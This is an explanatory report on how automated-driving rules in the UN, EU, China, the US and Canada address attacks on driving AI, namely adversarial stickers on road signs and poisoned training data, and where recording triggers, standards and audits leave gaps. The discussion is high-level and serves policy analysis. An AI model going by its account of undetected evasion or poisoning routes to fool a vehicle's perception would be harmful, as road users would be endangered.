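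The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, so it cannot settle such questions on its own. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a version of the guidance that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), GRVA was due to consider a revised draft in September 2026.

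### Recordings and the risks of sharing them

Investigators need recorded data as well as reports. Vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records how the driving system behaves around safety-related events, but it only helps if something triggers a recording. For heavy vehicles, OICA and CLEPA told the drafting group that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for detailed recordings and that a vehicle's last stop is an unreliable sign of a crash. They favoured a detected collision combined with one further trigger. That may well be right for crash research, but a lorry that runs an altered stop sign at a steady speed without hitting anything would set off neither a deceleration trigger nor a collision trigger.

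Collisions get more attention, because another proposal for the guidance requires a root cause analysis if the system is involved in one during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer has to show before approval how it dealt with the causes. An engineer doing this analysis would have good reason to photograph any road sign involved.

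Some critics think that the rules require manufacturers to share too much. SAFE (2026), a US advocacy group, told the US government that standardised data access and reporting could enable surveillance, coerced disclosure and reverse engineering. It wants reports limited to a "minimal viable dataset". The concern is partly justified for attacks on models. A report with a photograph of a sticker that reliably fools a certain car also shows readers how to carry out the attack, and an attack rates as much easier under the scoring method of ISO/SAE 21434 once the pattern is published. But if manufacturers withheld the photograph from authorities as well, nobody could check whether the same sticker worked on other cars. Restricting who may read such reports seems better than leaving out the details.

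The drafting group has asked for authority to amend both UN instruments, and at least two rounds of amendments are foreseen, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its list of future topics includes remote assistance, connectivity, data storage, in-service monitoring, safety case requirements and thresholds for system updates. The list has no separate entry for attacks on models, though several of these topics could cover them. A new UN task force on exchanging scenario information will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs). If its members agreed to include attack scenarios, a case of an altered sign in one country could be used in another country's tests.

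### The UN expert group on AI

In 2023 OICA's expert told GRVA that "poisoned data" was a major issue to address, according to a UNECE session report. At the same meeting, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union suggested considering a general ban on online learning and warned that map updates could harm the performance of automated driving.

Authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development. In response, the British and German proposal of March 2025 gave the World Forum's expert group four tasks: review existing standards and research, write guidance on best practice, report back, and consider whether more work is necessary. The EU's representative insisted that the results should not prejudge whether countries later draft binding requirements (GlobalAutoRegs).

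The group first aimed to finish in a year, but this was too ambitious. Its draft of April 2026 covered AI for perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end driving. The group noted in the draft that current regulations may need evaluation because developers test and update AI in particular ways. At a meeting in London on 3 and 4 June, the group limited the use cases to driving functions, heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 and revised the text again before sending it to the World Forum.

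UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* identifies seven risks that apply throughout a system's life. They include poor documentation and traceability, weak governance, and processes that drift over time. It also lists risks for each stage of development, such as the data management stage. UNECE's summary does not mention deliberately manipulated data or altered inputs.

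Traceability comes closest to addressing poisoned data, but the recommended practices come from documents with known gaps. These include ISO 26262, which deals with faults; ISO 21448, which excludes attackers; Regulations No. 155 and 156, which do not mention training data; and ISO 23894, a general standard on AI risk management. An authority that combined all of these would still lack a specific test for planted images. The group could fill this gap by drawing on ISO/IEC TR 5469 or ETSI's reports on securing AI, both of which discuss poisoning and evasion directly.

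In July the group considered moving the draft's table of practices for each risk into an annex and replacing it with a discussion of common themes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This might make the text easier to read, but the table would be more useful to an auditor deciding what to ask about labels. The group plans to submit a formal document to the World Forum in June 2027, so authorities approving the first vehicles under Regulation No. 185 will have only a draft to work from.

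### How far regional laws require evidence

The table gives a judgement of what a manufacturer would have to show before it sells a car. The reasons follow below.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Evidence on altered signs | Evidence on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation No. 155, EU rules on automated driving, later No. 185 | Yes, if the authority considers the threat or scenario relevant | Some, through duties on suppliers |
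| China | GB 44721:2026 and a cyber security standard | If a test scenario or the safety argument includes them | Possibly, through audits of the manufacturer's processes |
| United States | Self-certification and incident reports | No | No |
| Canada | Self-certification, with the GTR under consideration | No | No |

### European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of attack. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. If it applied directly to cars, a manufacturer would have to show what it had done about both stickers and planted images.

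But Article 15 does not apply directly, because Article 2(2) of the Act applies only a few other provisions to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. Those laws include the EU's two main regulations on vehicle approval, (EU) 2018/858 and (EU) 2019/2144. Articles 107 and 109 amend these regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further vehicle rules about AI safety components.

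Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than meeting it, so the Commission could add a clause on data poisoning to its rules for automated driving or conclude that Regulation No. 155 covers it well enough. Until it acts, the duty falls on the Commission, not on manufacturers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk requirements, to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The delay would make little difference to cars, because the exclusion in Article 2(2) does not depend on the timetable.

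The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The consolidated version on EUR-Lex dates from 24 March 2026. The regulation requires a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use. It also sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. These criteria would cover an altered stop sign only if it counted as relevant. An authority could reasonably decide that it does, because UN Regulation No. 155 already obliges the manufacturer to consider relevant threats beyond those listed in its Annex 5.

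Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon, which would make compliance a condition of selling vehicles of Level 3 and above. The Commission would probably have to adopt further rules to do this, which would be a good time to consider Article 15.

### China

China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and takes effect for new types in July 2027 and for all types in July 2028. China's representative told GRVA that the national rules build on the draft GTR with additional and more detailed provisions (session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026)). The industry ministry also mentioned stronger requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)).

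The most relevant addition is a set of standardised test scenarios, reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) on China.org.cn. If one scenario included a damaged or stickered sign, every manufacturer would have to pass the same test, and an authority could compare the results. To keep manufacturers from training their models on exactly that sign, the scenario could specify only the size and position of the stickers and let the tester choose the pattern.

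GB 44721 sets detailed rules for what a vehicle does when automated driving has to end. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the system must switch on the hazard lights and aim to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle must do much the same without relying on a person. These rules can protect against an attack only if the car detects that something is wrong. The procedure does not start if a model confidently misreads a stop sign as a speed limit, but it could start if the car also compares the sign with a map and finds a conflict.

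China's vehicle cyber security standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It requires a management system, as Regulation No. 155 does, and adds technical requirements and tests for external connections, communications, software updates and data in the vehicle. These would catch an attempt to install an altered model over the air. They are poorly suited to an adversarial sticker, which uses none of those channels, or to training labels that someone falsified at a supplier before the manufacturer signed the finished model.

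### United States and Canada

No US federal authority has to approve an automated vehicle or read a safety case before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, asked for comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) listed four topics: technical merit, conflicts with existing US standards, effects on innovation, and relevant data. It did not list cyber security, but SAFE raised it. The United States voted for the GTR in June and now has to put it through its own rule-making process.

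Existing US rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026 it applied to renew this requirement for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information (NHTSA). A company would probably have to report a crash if its car ran an altered stop sign and hit a cyclist, but it would not have to report that the car had run the same sign 160 times without hitting anyone. Federal law also allows NHTSA to order a recall for a safety defect. A model that stickers can reliably fool might qualify as one, but the agency would first have to find out about it.

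NHTSA's 2022 cyber security guidance describes attacks using altered road signs more directly than Annex 5 of Regulation No. 155 does. It recommends that manufacturers consider manipulated sensor signals, such as modified road signs, lidar spoofing and inputs that cause false detections in machine learning. The guidance is voluntary, so US manufacturers have no duty to show that they have considered these attacks.

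Canada also relies on self-certification. Transport Canada says it may adapt the GTR's text to Canadian law and publish a draft for comment. According to Sandhu and colleagues, it asked in a spring 2026 consultation whether Canadian driving conditions present risks that the GTR leaves out. The question was probably about conditions such as snow, but anyone who wants the Canadian rules to cover altered signs could use it to propose that.
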